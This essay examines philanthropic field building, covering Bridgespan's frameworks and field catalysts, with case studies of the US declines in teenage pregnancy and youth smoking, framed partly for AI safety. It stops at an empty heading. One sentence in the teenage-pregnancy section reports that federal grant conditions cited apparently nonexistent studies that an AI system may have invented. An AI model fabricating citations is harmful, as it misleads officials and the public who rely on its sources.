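# Field building as a route to population-level change, and what it offers new research fields such as AI safety

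## What field building is and how it differs from expanding one organisation

Field building means strengthening the whole set of people and organisations that work on a problem, especially the links between them, instead of expanding any one of them. Foundations usually fund this work, paying for things that a single charity has little reason to buy, such as research on the size of the problem, regular meetings, shared data, training, and a plan that many groups agree to follow. The aim is population-level change, which is a measurable shift in the condition of a whole population, such as a fall in a country's smoking rate. A clinic that helps its own patients stop smoking may do them a great deal of good without noticeably changing the national rate.

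Youth mentoring in the United States shows the difference between a large organisation and a field builder. Big Brothers Big Sisters of America, the country's largest mentoring organisation, reached more than 200,000 young people in 2014. MENTOR, a separate national body, builds the field by developing standards, research and tools for mentoring as a whole. In 2014 the field had more than 5,000 organisations serving three million young people, and another 15 million needed a mentor. These figures come from *Transformative Scale*, a 2014 Stanford Social Innovation Review article by Jeffrey Bradach and Abe Grindle of the Bridgespan Group, a nonprofit that advises foundations and charities.

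Much of the current vocabulary comes from Bridgespan. Its report *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues, 2020) defines a field as the set of individuals and organisations that work on a common social problem, often with a shared body of knowledge, and field building as the activities or investments that unlock a field's progress towards impact at scale. Read strictly, the definition of field building covers only efforts that succeed. A more useful definition would cover any activity or funding meant to strengthen a field, including efforts that fail.

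Fields can overlap, and a broad field can contain narrower ones. Criminal justice reform, for example, includes the fields of bail reform, police reform and sentencing reform. Narrow fields can hinder each other. Janet Froetscher, who runs a family foundation active in early childhood, told Farnham and colleagues that problem-based fields end up "fighting against each other" when nobody attends to the broader issue. For instance, campaigners for universal pre-kindergarten and for better home-based childcare may compete for the same public money unless somebody works to increase the total.

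The members of a social-change field share a problem, and they may have little else in common. This makes a field different from a profession such as law, whose members share training and a licence to practise, or an academic discipline such as political science, whose members share a subject. When the Ford Foundation began working on school discipline in 2009, the field consisted largely of civil rights organisations worried about how many Black and brown children schools suspended or expelled. Ford brought in teachers and principals, who make those decisions, and then judges, because pupils who drop out of school often end up in court. Farnham and colleagues expressly exclude professional and academic fields from their report, which matters for AI safety (research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems) because much of that field is research. The distinction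 is not always clear even in their own work, since their list of fields includes hospice and palliative care, which is partly a branch of medicine.

Social movements are harder to separate from fields. A movement is collective action by many people to change laws, norms or power, and some of the funders and leaders whom Farnham and colleagues interviewed used the two words interchangeably. Others objected strongly, saying that movements draw their power from ordinary people, take on several issues at once and set out to disrupt existing power structures. They said that calling a movement a field risks handing control of it to institutions. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis calls one form of this danger movement capture, in which funders steer a movement away from its members' priorities. In her example, the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, needed money from a foundation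 called the Garland Fund in the early twentieth century, and moved its main effort from fighting anti-Black violence to education and economic opportunity to secure it.

### The case for and against relying on scale

The obvious alternative to field building is to expand a programme that works, but few American nonprofits grow very large this way. In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, Foster and Fine (2007) counted more than 200,000 nonprofits founded since 1970, of which only 144, or about one in 1,400, had reached $50 million in annual revenue.

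The ratio makes growth look rarer than it is for nonprofits that seek it, because most never try to become large and the 144 leave out hospitals and colleges. The article was also meant as encouragement. In the edition on Bridgespan's website, which is credited to Foster and Perreault, they stress that more nonprofits achieve substantial growth than people generally think. A 2024 Bridgespan follow-up in the Stanford Social Innovation Review found 297 nonprofits above $50 million among those founded since 1990, without adjusting the threshold for inflation. The few large organisations also matter a good deal, since those with revenue above $25 million make up less than 2 percent of American nonprofits but raise 45 percent of the sector's revenue, according to Bridgespan research cited in *Nonprofit innovation fuels fundraising success in small and midsize organizations* (Kelley and Reis, 2026).

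A stronger objection to relying on scale is that even successful organisations reach only a small share of the people they aim to help. Bradach gave two examples in Bridgespan's *Scale That Transforms Society* (2014). The Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends registered nurses to visit low-income first-time mothers from pregnancy until the child turns two, was serving 26,000 mothers in 43 states, under 2 percent of those who qualified. KIPP, a network of charter schools, had 141 schools and more than 50,000 students, under 1 percent of the school-age children living in poverty. Year Up trains disadvantaged young adults for work, and 84 percent of its graduates were in full-time jobs or college within four months. It had grown from 22 students in 2001 to more than 2,000 a year by 2014, but some 6.7 million low-income young adults were out of work and out of school at the time.

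Bradach argued that even an organisation growing by 20 percent a year, which is very fast, would need many decades to approach the size of such problems. Two of his own examples would take less time. At that rate, the Nurse-Family Partnership, starting from 2 percent of eligible mothers, would reach all of them in about 22 years, and KIPP, starting from 1 percent, would need about 26. Year Up, starting from a far smaller share, would need about 45. Field building is not obviously faster, since by Farnham and colleagues' account the changes in palliative care took 20 years and the fight for same-sex marriage more than 40. The harder part of expanding one organisation is sustaining 20 percent growth for a generation, because somebody has to pay for each additional client.

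The strongest argument for scaling a proven programme also starts from the Nurse-Family Partnership. Bradach and Grindle put its benefits to society at $5.70 for every dollar spent when it is well run. In 2010 Congress committed $1.5 billion over five years to home visits for expectant and new mothers, but 13 programmes eventually qualified for the money. Steve Goldberg, a reader commenting on Bradach's article, thought this was wasteful because many of the others were far less effective. He argued that a programme that more than pays for itself should be fully funded. Bradach agreed with scaling what works, but added that the Nurse-Family Partnership would have met less than 10 percent of the need even if it had received all the federal money.

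A funder who expands a well-tested programme has a fair idea of what the next million dollars will buy, and can check afterwards. Funders of field building have no comparable way to predict or check results. Bradach and Grindle, who recommend field building, warn that such investments take a long time to play out and that their effectiveness can be hard to assess. In Bridgespan's *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change*, Zoë Stemm-Calderon of the Raikes Foundation says some funders conclude, "It's hard to measure, so it's hard to invest in." Nor does a good programme's limited reach prove that field building would do better. Year Up had served about 17,500 young adults by 2018, while the number out of work and out of the classroom had doubled since 2000, from three million to six million. These figures show that Year Up alone could not shrink the problem, but not whether a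 better-coordinated field would have done so.

Some organisations reach very large numbers of people on their own. One Acre Fund, which trains African smallholders and sells them seed and other farm supplies on credit, started with 38 farmers in Kenya in 2006 and was working with more than four million in nine countries by 2024. It could grow this much partly because farmers repay their loans, and by 2022 earned income made up 65 percent of its revenue. *Sesame Street* changed early childhood television almost single-handedly. The usual limits on growth are much weaker where clients can pay, or where a broadcast can deliver the product to more people at almost no extra cost.

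Some approaches fall between expanding one organisation and building a field. The American YMCA adopted a diabetes prevention programme from the National Institutes of Health that cut new cases of type 2 diabetes by 58 percent among people at risk. It replaced one-to-one sessions led by health professionals with group sessions led by trained community instructors, and got the same results at a quarter of the cost. It also persuaded health insurers to pay, and had spread the programme to 614 locations by 2014. This scaled the programme without much enlarging any organisation. Bradach and Grindle list nine such routes, including strengthening a field. A later Bridgespan study, *A New Look at Strategic Pathways for Solving Social Problems at Scale* (Fisher, Zandt and colleagues, 2025), looked at the strategies of about 80 organisations trying to help far more people without growing beyond a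 sustainable size.

If a tested programme exists and the main obstacle is a lack of money, expanding it is the safer use of a grant. Field building has more to offer when the obstacle is a law or a social norm, when nobody yet knows what works, or when the efforts of the groups involved conflict.

### From the Strong Field Framework to field catalysts

Foundations were building fields well before anyone wrote manuals on it. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, spent two decades from the 1980s funding the theory, practitioner organisations and shared infrastructure of conflict resolution. By 2004 the term "field building" was familiar enough for Hirschhorn and Gilmore to write *Ideas in Philanthropic Field Building*, a discussion guide for foundation staff.

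Bridgespan's first framework, the James Irvine Foundation's *The Strong Field Framework* (June 2009), is a method for finding out where a field is weak. It has five components: a shared identity, standards of practice, a knowledge base, leadership and grassroots support, and funding with supporting policy. A foundation would rate each component after interviewing people from every part of the field, 10 to 15 for a quick assessment or 25 to 50 for a thorough one. The framework defined a field more strictly than Bridgespan later did, requiring members to share a set of approaches as well as a goal. It warned that foster care might be too broad to assess as one field because the people in it disagreed about both. It also treated medicine and law, with their trained practitioners and specialised practice, as the classic model, and concluded that strong social-change fields should look similar.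 Eleven years later, Bridgespan's definition left out professions, and its list of components no longer included standards of practice.

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2018, Taz Hussein, Matt Plummer and Bill Breen described the field catalyst, an intermediary that coordinates a field's members towards a shared goal, usually without delivering services itself. Their opening example is the Roll Back Malaria Partnership, founded in 1998, which raises awareness, passes technical information between governments and aid groups, and mobilises funding, but has never treated a patient or handed out a bed net. Hussein, Plummer and Breen gave catalysts four traits: they aim at population-level change, influence what others do instead of acting directly, concentrate on getting things done and not on consensus, and are "built to win, not to last". Bridgespan (2025) notes that others call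 such bodies systems orchestrators, ecosystem builders, network weavers or backbones.

The 100,000 Homes Campaign, which the American nonprofit Community Solutions ran to house chronically homeless people, is the clearest example of how a catalyst can move a field without controlling it. The federal government held most of the money for housing. Community Solutions supplied an index that used facts such as recent hospital visits to rank homeless people by their risk of dying on the street, so that a town could decide whom to house first. It worked with 186 communities, challenged each to house 2.5 percent of its chronically homeless population every month, and published their progress. After a national news broadcast early in the campaign presented Community Solutions as the hero, the staff made it a rule that if the press would mention only one organisation, it should be the local one. The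 campaign reached its target within four years.

Hussein, Plummer and Breen surveyed 15 fields. Eight had produced large change, four were still working towards it and three were emerging. They found a catalyst in each of the eight, and it typically emerged near the point where progress sped up. They called this a correlation and added that catalysts deserve only part of the credit.

### What Bridgespan's 2020 report recommends

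For the 2020 report, Farnham and colleagues widened their search, spending six months reviewing the literature, studying more than 35 fields and interviewing over 30 field leaders. Their list of fields has 36 entries, from seatbelt use to polio eradication, and counts climate change, climate adaptation and climate mitigation separately. They also drew on Bridgespan's own work for funders. This evidence is better for showing patterns than for proving causes.

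The main pattern is a progression through three phases, each with its own priorities for funders.

| Phase | State of the field | What funders should pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Impact is scattered, and only a small part of the problem is being solved | Research on the problem's size and on what works; leadership development; a wide range of separate solutions; coordination between related groups |
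| Forming | Impact becomes more consistent as groups begin to coordinate | A field-level agenda; infrastructure such as catalysts, regular meetings and technical help; efforts to bring in other funders |
| Evolving and sustaining | Impact accelerates, and the field can reach impact at scale and then hold it | Occasions for the field to take stock together; infrastructure that adapts to new conditions |

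The phases have no set length. Several fields are still emerging after decades of work, and few fields in the study had reached the last phase. Field builders do not control the pace, either. Bail reform sped up when the Black Lives Matter movement drew public attention to the injustice of money bail. Service learning, which combines classroom teaching with community service, grew quickly because it could use the networks of two older fields.

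Farnham and colleagues track a field's progress by five characteristics. The knowledge base is the research that shows how big the problem is and what stands in the way of solving it. The actors are the people and organisations involved, who are more varied in advanced fields. The field-level agenda is the set of complementary approaches that the actors agree to pursue. A young field hardly has one, and each group runs its own experiment. Infrastructure connects the actors through meetings, data, training, technical help and pooled funds. Resources include money and favours, such as an introduction to another funder. Farnham and colleagues say that resources and infrastructure make the other three possible, and that all five mature at roughly the same rate.

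Impact investing, which seeks a social return as well as a financial one, is one of the report's examples of infrastructure. The Rockefeller Foundation developed a membership body, the Global Impact Investing Network, which helped define the term, published a catalogue of standard measures and set up a database of funds. By 2018 it had 280 members in 41 countries. Farnham and colleagues credit this groundwork with helping the field grow from $2.5 billion in 2010 to an estimated $12.2 billion in 2015, though no one knows how much of that growth would have happened anyway.

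The report's main warning to funders is about timing. It found that a number of investments that should have worked, including funding for field catalysts, produced no significant results, and it attributes this to the fields not being ready. This qualifies the enthusiasm of 2018, although unreadiness is much easier to see after an investment has failed than before. The report also revises the claim that catalysts are not built to last, since some fields seem to need a permanent coordinating body when new threats appear. It advises funders to hand leadership over to a catalyst or another organisation in the field as the field matures. Daniel Stid of the Hewlett Foundation judges whether field building has worked by whether grantees start collaborating on their own.

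In February 2026, *Field Building on Multiple Timescales* (Nothmann, Farnham and Slobig, 2026) added public-sector systems as a sixth characteristic, which brought back some of the 2009 framework's concern with policy. Its example is Indonesia, where at least 12 ministries and agencies have programmes that touch on early childhood. The Tanoto Foundation helped train hundreds of civil servants there to use evidence in designing and evaluating policy. Bellwether (2026), an American education nonprofit, also argues that public systems can change practice at scale and that philanthropy cannot replace their funding. Government funding matters for scaling a single organisation too, since it was the main source of money for 40 percent of the large nonprofits in Foster and Fine's study.

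Nothmann and colleagues also sort investments by time instead of by phase. In the near term, a funder might rescue key organisations, as the Skoll Foundation did with an emergency fund for grantees hit by cuts to foreign aid in 2025. Over three to seven years, it might build infrastructure, research and ties with government. Beyond that, the work is to agree on what the system should look like. The two schemes are compatible, but the newer one suits a funder who must deal with a crisis before a field reaches the right phase.

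The 2020 report ends with four principles for funders. The first is to take a holistic view, which includes knowing what other funders are doing. Stid points out that two foundations can agree completely about a field's needs and still work at cross-purposes if one gives flexible grants over several years and the other requires the same grantees to carry out narrowly specified projects.

Funders should also balance planned work with quick reactions to events. The Ford Foundation had long supported changes to sentencing, and in 2016 it saw a chance to change bail too. Community groups, led by a Ford grantee, then bailed out mothers across the country to draw attention to people held before trial because they were poor. Ford and a partner pledged $1.5 million to a pooled fund for local advocacy, and other donors soon added $5 million. These quick reactions won a vote in California's legislature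 in 2018 to abolish cash bail. But the law relied on algorithms to assess defendants' risk. Many of its original supporters feared the algorithms would be racially biased and turned against it, and the state's voters rejected it in a referendum in November 2020.

The third principle is to share decisions with the people closest to the problem. Farnham and colleagues say that neglecting equity and inclusion is a common reason fields stall, and they ask funders to give up some of their power. This is in tension with the 2018 article, in which successful catalysts consult widely but keep decisions within a small group. Evan Wolfson, who founded Freedom to Marry, the catalyst in the campaign for same-sex marriage, defends the older view in Farnham and colleagues' report: "It's not about getting everyone to agree; you need a critical mass."

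Last, funders should commit for the long term, often at least a decade. The Chorus Foundation, which works on climate change, makes ten-year grants that its grantees may spend as they see fit. Most foundations prefer short grants with detailed plans and targets, and Farnham and colleagues admit that Bridgespan at times helped clients write strategies too prescriptive for a field to use. Field building also receives little money. In a 2017 Bridgespan study, which defined the term much more broadly than the 2020 report, it received 7 percent of American donors' gifts above $10 million.

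## The fall in teenage pregnancy in the United States

Farnham and colleagues illustrate their three phases with the effort to prevent unintended teenage pregnancy in the United States. The pregnancy rate peaked in 1990 at 117 per 1,000 girls aged 15 to 19 and fell 63 percent, to 43, by 2013. More recent figures exist for births, though these leave out pregnancies that end in abortion or miscarriage. The teenage birth rate fell from 61.8 per 1,000 in 1991 to 17.4 in 2018. In 2025 it reached a record low of 11.7, according to provisional figures in *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This was 7 percent lower than in 2024 and 81 percent lower than in 1991. LAist's *Teen birth rates hit another historical low in 2025, CDC says* reported that teenagers still had nearly 126,000 babies in 2025.

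The teenage pregnancy rate was already falling when the field began to grow, and it kept falling as the field grew. A fall this large would be a strong argument for field building if the field caused it.

### How the field formed

Before 1996, hardly anyone treated teenage pregnancy as a problem of its own. Reproductive health groups taught sex education and supplied contraceptives as part of their wider work, and the main federal programme focused on helping teenagers who were already parents. The teenage birth rate rose by nearly 25 percent between 1987 and 1991, and in his 1995 State of the Union address President Clinton called teenage pregnancy the country's "most serious social problem". The National Campaign to Prevent Teen Pregnancy started work in 1996. Now called Power to Decide, it is the field's main catalyst.

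The National Campaign set out to cut the teenage pregnancy rate by a third in ten years. The country reached that target in 2005, a year early, according to *Power to Decide*, a 2025 case study by Student Experience Research Network and The Bridgespan Group. The organisation was always small, spending between $5 million and $16 million a year in 2024 dollars. It published research and brought together groups that had not worked on pregnancy before, including churches and a Latino civil rights organisation. It also worked with the makers of television shows and magazines on how they portrayed sex, contraception and pregnancy.

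Its staff presented teenage pregnancy as a matter of education, poverty and child welfare as well as reproductive health, which gave conservatives and liberals a reason to work together. In 1996 both parties supported a bill that restricted welfare benefits for young parents and required abstinence education. The alliance weakened in the mid-2000s, after research showed that teaching abstinence alone did not work.

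In 2005 the National Campaign widened its mission to cover unplanned pregnancy among adults. According to Power to Decide's own history, this was because teenage pregnancies were falling while unintended pregnancies among people in their twenties were steady or rising. The organisation also began to serve the public directly, which catalysts usually avoid. In 2011 it launched Bedsider, a birth control information website, in partnership with Planned Parenthood, the country's best-known provider of contraception and abortion.

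### Federal money and the fights over it

Large federal grants for prevention began only in 2010, two decades after the pregnancy rate peaked. Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program after the birth rate began to rise again in the mid-2000s. Three quarters of its grant money pays for copying programmes that rigorous evaluations have found effective, and one quarter pays for testing new ones, which can qualify for the larger share if they prove effective. Congress also set up the Personal Responsibility Education Program in 2010. It teaches both abstinence and contraception and started with $75 million a year, according to the *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) in a lawsuit that several states brought over the programme's grants.

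The first Trump administration cut short all 81 Teen Pregnancy Prevention grants in 2017. Grantees sued repeatedly, and in 2018 Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson restored the money to all of them, according to the investigative news outlet Reveal. In 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services told grantees to remove what it called gender ideology and material that normalised sex between minors. A judge struck down that policy in October 2025 because it was too vague to follow and the department had not justified it. In the second programme, the states alleged that the department had already ended California's grant over gender ideology and was threatening theirs.

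In June 2026 the department cancelled 53 of the 67 Teen Pregnancy Prevention grants two years early and without notice. Its new conditions for future grants required an abstinence-only approach and lessons in "body literacy", an understanding of how the healthy body works. One grantee, the New York charity Children's Aid, had been receiving $936,700 a year to teach classes, train school staff and employ teenagers as peer educators (Langreo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*).

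Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new conditions on August 19, 2026, while a lawsuit against them continues. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reported that the conditions also cited studies that appear not to exist and that an AI system may have made up. Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims had the power to do so. Nearly $70 million in grants remained cancelled, according to *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (South Seattle Emerald, 2026).

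The bipartisan support that the National Campaign cultivated has partly survived in Congress. Both parties have voted to fund the programme since 2010, and for 2026 Congress provided $101 million after the administration proposed no funding. But the executive branch decides who receives the grants and on what terms, and the field has had to defend its funding in court under both Trump administrations.

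Power to Decide now covers much more than teenage pregnancy. In 2020 it created AbortionFinder, a directory of abortion providers, which became more important after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Its chief executive, Raegan McDonald-Mosley, has left for the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, and it appointed two of its executives to run it jointly while the board looked for a successor. One of them, Rachel Fey, still held the interim post when Power to Decide (2026) condemned the grant cancellations in June. Private donors have also changed their priorities, and Farnham and colleagues found that they were putting more money into protecting abortion access than into prevention.

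### How much of the decline the field caused

The timing of the decline offers little evidence that the National Campaign contributed to it. Pregnancy rates had already been falling for about six years when the campaign began. They fell by one third between 1996 and 2005, or about 4.4 percent a year, which is only slightly faster than the average of about 4.2 percent a year over the rest of the period from 1990 to 2013. This comparison cannot rule out an effect, because the National Campaign also existed for most of those other years. Later birth figures also weaken the case that the field caused the decline. The birth rate fell by about 4.6 percent a year between 1991 and 2018, but by about 5.5 percent a year from then to 2025, when the field's main catalyst had moved on to broader work and its federal funding was less secure.

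Federal grants could have contributed only to the later part of the decline. Cooper's opinion in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) suggests that the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program has been "a resounding success", judging by a fall of roughly two thirds in the teenage birth rate over two decades. But the first few of those years came before the programme existed, and the trend alone cannot show what caused the later decline. The programme is also small. Its 2026 budget comes to roughly $9 for each girl aged 15 to 19, based on the population of about 10.8 million implied by the 2025 birth figures. There is good evidence that some of the courses it pays for change the behaviour of the teenagers who take them, but this does not show that the programme has lowered the national rate.

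Teenage pregnancies can fall because fewer teenagers have sex or because more of them use contraception. Farnham and colleagues report that researchers first credited both, but that later researchers doubted the effect of delaying sex and gave more weight to contraception. Farnham and colleagues don't estimate how much each contributed. If contraception accounts for most of the fall, the field is more likely to have contributed to it, since many of its members supplied contraceptives or taught teenagers how to use them.

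However, teenage sexual activity has fallen sharply since then. Cooper's opinion cites federal surveys in which the share of high school students who had ever had sex fell from about half in 2013 to about a third in recent years. The share who were currently sexually active fell from about a third to a fifth, a drop of roughly 40 percent. The teenage birth rate fell by 38 percent between 2017 and 2025. The periods and age groups do not match exactly, but less sex could plausibly explain a large part of the recent decline in births. The field could claim credit for that part only with evidence that its work led teenagers to delay sex.

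#### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of anything connected with the field is a study of MTV's *16 and Pregnant*, a television series that began in June 2009 and followed real teenagers through the last months of pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. In *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, the economists Kearney and Levine (2014) estimated that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3 percent in the 18 months after it began, which was 24 percent of the total decline in that time. A summary of the paper on the Brookings Institution's website gives an earlier estimate of 5.7 percent, or about a third of the decline.

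The series was broadcast across the whole country at once, so no region could serve as a comparison group. Kearney and Levine instead compared local television markets with larger and smaller audiences. Because the size of a local audience might reflect how common teenage pregnancy already was, they used MTV's local ratings from before the series began to predict how many people would watch it. They found that births fell more after June 2009 in places where MTV was already popular, as would be expected if the series worked, and that interest in contraception and abortion rose on Google and Twitter. Some of the fall in births may have come from abortions, which would not have helped meet the National Campaign's target because that target was for pregnancies.

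This method works only if births would have followed the same trend in both kinds of market without the series. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020) disputed this in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*. In a 2018 version of their critique, they showed that in the two years before the series, births to Black teenagers were falling more slowly in markets where MTV was popular, and births to Hispanic teenagers were falling faster. They suspected that the 2008 recession had affected ethnic groups differently, and the estimated effect of the series shrank when they allowed for this. They also repeated the analysis as if the series had started in various earlier years, and found a fall in births for some of these false dates too, which suggests that the method can find an effect where none exists.

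In their reply, *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine (2018) pointed out that white teenagers drove much of their result and that the earlier trends for this group did look parallel. The effect for white teenagers became statistically insignificant when Jaeger and colleagues gave each market its own time trend, but Kearney and Levine argued that this left too little variation to detect an effect. They conceded that surviving every such test would make their results stronger.

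Kearney and Levine also ran their own test with an invented start date in early 2008. It gave an estimate of −1.3 (standard error 1.7), compared with −3.6 for the real date. They took this as a sign that the earlier trends were parallel, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out a false effect as large as the real estimate. In a paper prompted by the dispute, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, Kahn-Lang and Lang (2020) warn against this kind of inference. They add that parallel trends beforehand would not prove that the trends would have stayed parallel.

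The series may well have reduced births, but the 4.3 percent estimate is too uncertain to rely on. Even if it is correct, about three quarters of the decline over those 18 months had other causes. It is also unclear how much credit the field should get for the series. Farnham and colleagues count it among the field's efforts to change how people think about teenage pregnancy. Student Experience Research Network and The Bridgespan Group cite the finding in their account of Power to Decide's media work, but they don't mention the critique or say what the organisation contributed.

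#### The trend in other rich countries

Teenage pregnancy also fell in rich countries that the National Campaign did not serve. *Changes in conceptions in women younger than 18 years* compares birth rates among girls aged 15 to 17 across the European Union. Between 2004 and 2014, the average for the 28 member countries fell 22 percent, from 7.7 to 6.0 per 1,000, and the United Kingdom's rate halved, from 13.6 to 6.8.

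The British figures offer some support for organised prevention, because England had a national Teenage Pregnancy Strategy and conceptions fell more in areas that received more of its funding. But conceptions also fell more in poorer areas. If the money went mainly to areas with high rates, conceptions may have fallen more there simply because the rates started higher.

The American birth rate for ages 15 to 19 fell by an average of about 37 percent a decade between 1991 and 2018. If the average European decline is a rough guide, a little over half of the American decline would have happened anyway. The comparison is crude because the ages and years differ and European countries were making efforts of their own. The United States also started from a much higher rate, and its rate is still more than twice that of France or Canada and more than five times that of Sweden.

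The field therefore probably caused well under half of the decline. Changes in social norms and the economy, which Farnham and colleagues acknowledge as possible causes, may also explain part of what remains after subtracting the shared trend. The field most plausibly contributed by helping more teenagers get and use contraception, which clinics and schools were already doing before 1996. The National Campaign may have made that work better coordinated and easier for politicians to support, but there is no good estimate of how many pregnancies this prevented.

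## The fall in youth smoking in the United States

The share of American high school students who had smoked a cigarette in the past 30 days fell from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 1.8 percent in 2025. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which funds work on health, spent nearly $700 million on tobacco control between 1991 and 2009. It also helped create the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the field's main catalyst. The causes of the decline are easier to study than those of the fall in teenage pregnancy, because economists have measured how much smoking falls when cigarette prices rise or smoking bans take effect. It is harder to tell how many of the taxes and bans would have passed without an organised field.

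### How far smoking fell

Farnham and colleagues report that youth smoking fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 8 percent in 2018, but the two figures come from different surveys. The first is from the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which the CDC conducts among high school students in odd-numbered years. The second is probably from the National Youth Tobacco Survey, an annual federal survey. *New U.S. Survey Shows Broad Declines in Youth Tobacco Use, Including E-Cigarettes* (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2017) reports that the high school rate in that survey was 8 percent in 2016. Both surveys count students as smokers if they smoked at least once in the past 30 days.

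The decline is just as clear within a single survey. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the smoking rate fell by 70 percent between 1997 and 2015, from 36.4 to 10.8 percent, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Historic Decline in Youth Smoking Is Terrific News* (2016). In Monitoring the Future, another long-running survey, the rate among 12th graders fell from a peak of 36.5 percent in 1996–97 to 10.5 percent in 2016 (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2016).

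Nothmann and colleagues write that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids has contributed to a 94 percent fall in youth smoking since 1996, and the Campaign's page *U.S. Tobacco Control* now gives 95 percent. These figures are plausible. The fall from 36.4 percent in 1997 to the 1.8 percent reported in the Campaign's *National Survey Shows Long-Term Drop in Youth Tobacco Use* (2026) is also 95 percent, although that comparison again mixes the two federal surveys. But both claims start from the peak. The Campaign acknowledged in its comments on the 2001 results that youth smoking had only returned to its level of ten years earlier, so the first few years of the decline reversed a recent rise.

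Many teenagers took up vaping as smoking fell. In 2019, 20 percent of middle and high school students used e-cigarettes, according to Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth*. The Food and Drug Administration's latest *Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)* (2026) reports that in 2025, 5.2 percent used e-cigarettes, 1.4 percent smoked cigarettes, and 7.2 percent, or about two million students, used some tobacco product. Monitoring the Future found that vaping was much more common among high school seniors, 15.7 percent of whom vaped in 2025. The share of seniors using nicotine pouches rose from 1.4 percent in 2023 to 4.4 percent in 2025, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

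Vaping may have replaced some smoking. High school smoking fell by 31 percent from 2013 to 2015, while vaping was spreading quickly. But smoking did not rebound when vaping fell after 2019, which suggests that other causes were also keeping it down.

### From research grants to a national campaign

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had little experience with tobacco when Steven Schroeder became its president in 1990 and made it a priority. The field was already decades old, but most tobacco researchers were studying patterns of smoking and rates of cancer. The foundation began with an area other foundations had neglected, approving $5 million in 1992 for research on which government policies reduce tobacco use. Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a draft review for another grantmaker, describes two important results. The economist Frank Chaloupka showed that higher prices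 reduce smoking among teenagers and young adults. John Slade, a medical researcher, searched court records, patents and industry papers for evidence that tobacco met the legal definition of a drug, and the FDA cited this work when it moved to regulate nicotine in 1996.

The foundation also paid for advocacy in the states. It authorised the SmokeLess States programme in 1993, made the first grants to coalitions in 19 states, and eventually supported 48 statewide coalitions, at a cost of roughly $100 million. State branches of charities such as the American Cancer Society often housed the coalitions. The foundation could not pay for lobbying, so the coalitions had to raise matching money from others.

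Teenage smoking rose anyway, and the foundation concluded, by Nothmann and colleagues' account, that its policy work was valuable but not enough to change the national rate. In January 1996 it committed $20 million to the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, now the Campaign, which it launched with the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Medical Association. The center was to supply information and strategy to the whole field and answer the industry-funded Tobacco Institute. The foundation gave it $84 million over 11 years, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco*. This included a $50 million grant in 1999, which was still the foundation's largest to a single organisation when The Chronicle of Philanthropy published *Tobacco Road Block* in 2005.

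The foundation kept supporting work in the states alongside the national strategy. In 1996 it increased funding for SmokeLess States and told the coalitions to concentrate on changing laws, and from 2000 it required them to work only on that. Meanwhile, it built ties with groups outside the usual health charities, including tobacco farmers and White House advisers.

### What each part of the field did

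Medical researchers first made the case against smoking, and the Surgeon General's 1964 report brought it to the public. The share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968, according to Bridgespan's *Tobacco Control*. Later research on secondhand smoke gave nonsmokers a reason of their own to demand restrictions.

States passed the first smoke-free laws of the 1970s. Arizona limited smoking in some places in 1973, Connecticut restricted it in restaurants in 1974, and Minnesota restricted it in private workplaces in 1975. Towns and cities made much of the later progress, starting with Berkeley, California, which passed the first local restrictions on smoking in restaurants in 1977. After California's voters rejected statewide restrictions in 1978 and 1980, San Francisco, Los Angeles and many other cities in the state passed their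 own. Nonsmokers' groups, mostly funded by concerned citizens, campaigned for local laws across the country, and more than 500 municipalities had passed them by 1992. *The Impact of Tax and Smoke-Free Air Policy Changes* (Chaloupka, Levy and Huang, 2011) reports that by early 2010, 34 states had banned smoking in some combination of restaurants, bars and private workplaces.

In 1988 Californian voters raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and set aside part of the money for a tobacco control programme. Massachusetts followed in 1992. During the 11 years of SmokeLess States, 35 states with coalitions raised their taxes, by an average of 51 cents. The federal tax rose from 16 cents in 1990 to just over $1 in 2009.

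State governments sued tobacco companies to recover what Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had spent on treating smokers. In the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, the companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. They also agreed to stop using cartoon characters in advertisements and stop advertising in places where many young people would see it. The settlement funded a new charity, the American Legacy Foundation, which in 2000 launched the truth campaign, a series of anti-smoking advertisements aimed at teenagers.

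Anti-smoking advertising had worked before. In the years before 1971, anti-smoking broadcasts cut annual consumption by 531 cigarettes per person, while tobacco advertising raised it by 95, according to an estimate in the National Cancer Institute's *The Role of the Media* (2020). Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, and anti-smoking messages became less common too.

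Federal regulation came last, in 2009, when Congress gave the FDA broad authority over how companies make and sell tobacco. This followed a decade of lobbying in which the Campaign was a prominent adviser. The foundation spent about 18 percent of its tobacco money on helping smokers quit, for example by getting health insurers graded on whether doctors advised patients to stop.

### How the tobacco industry fought back

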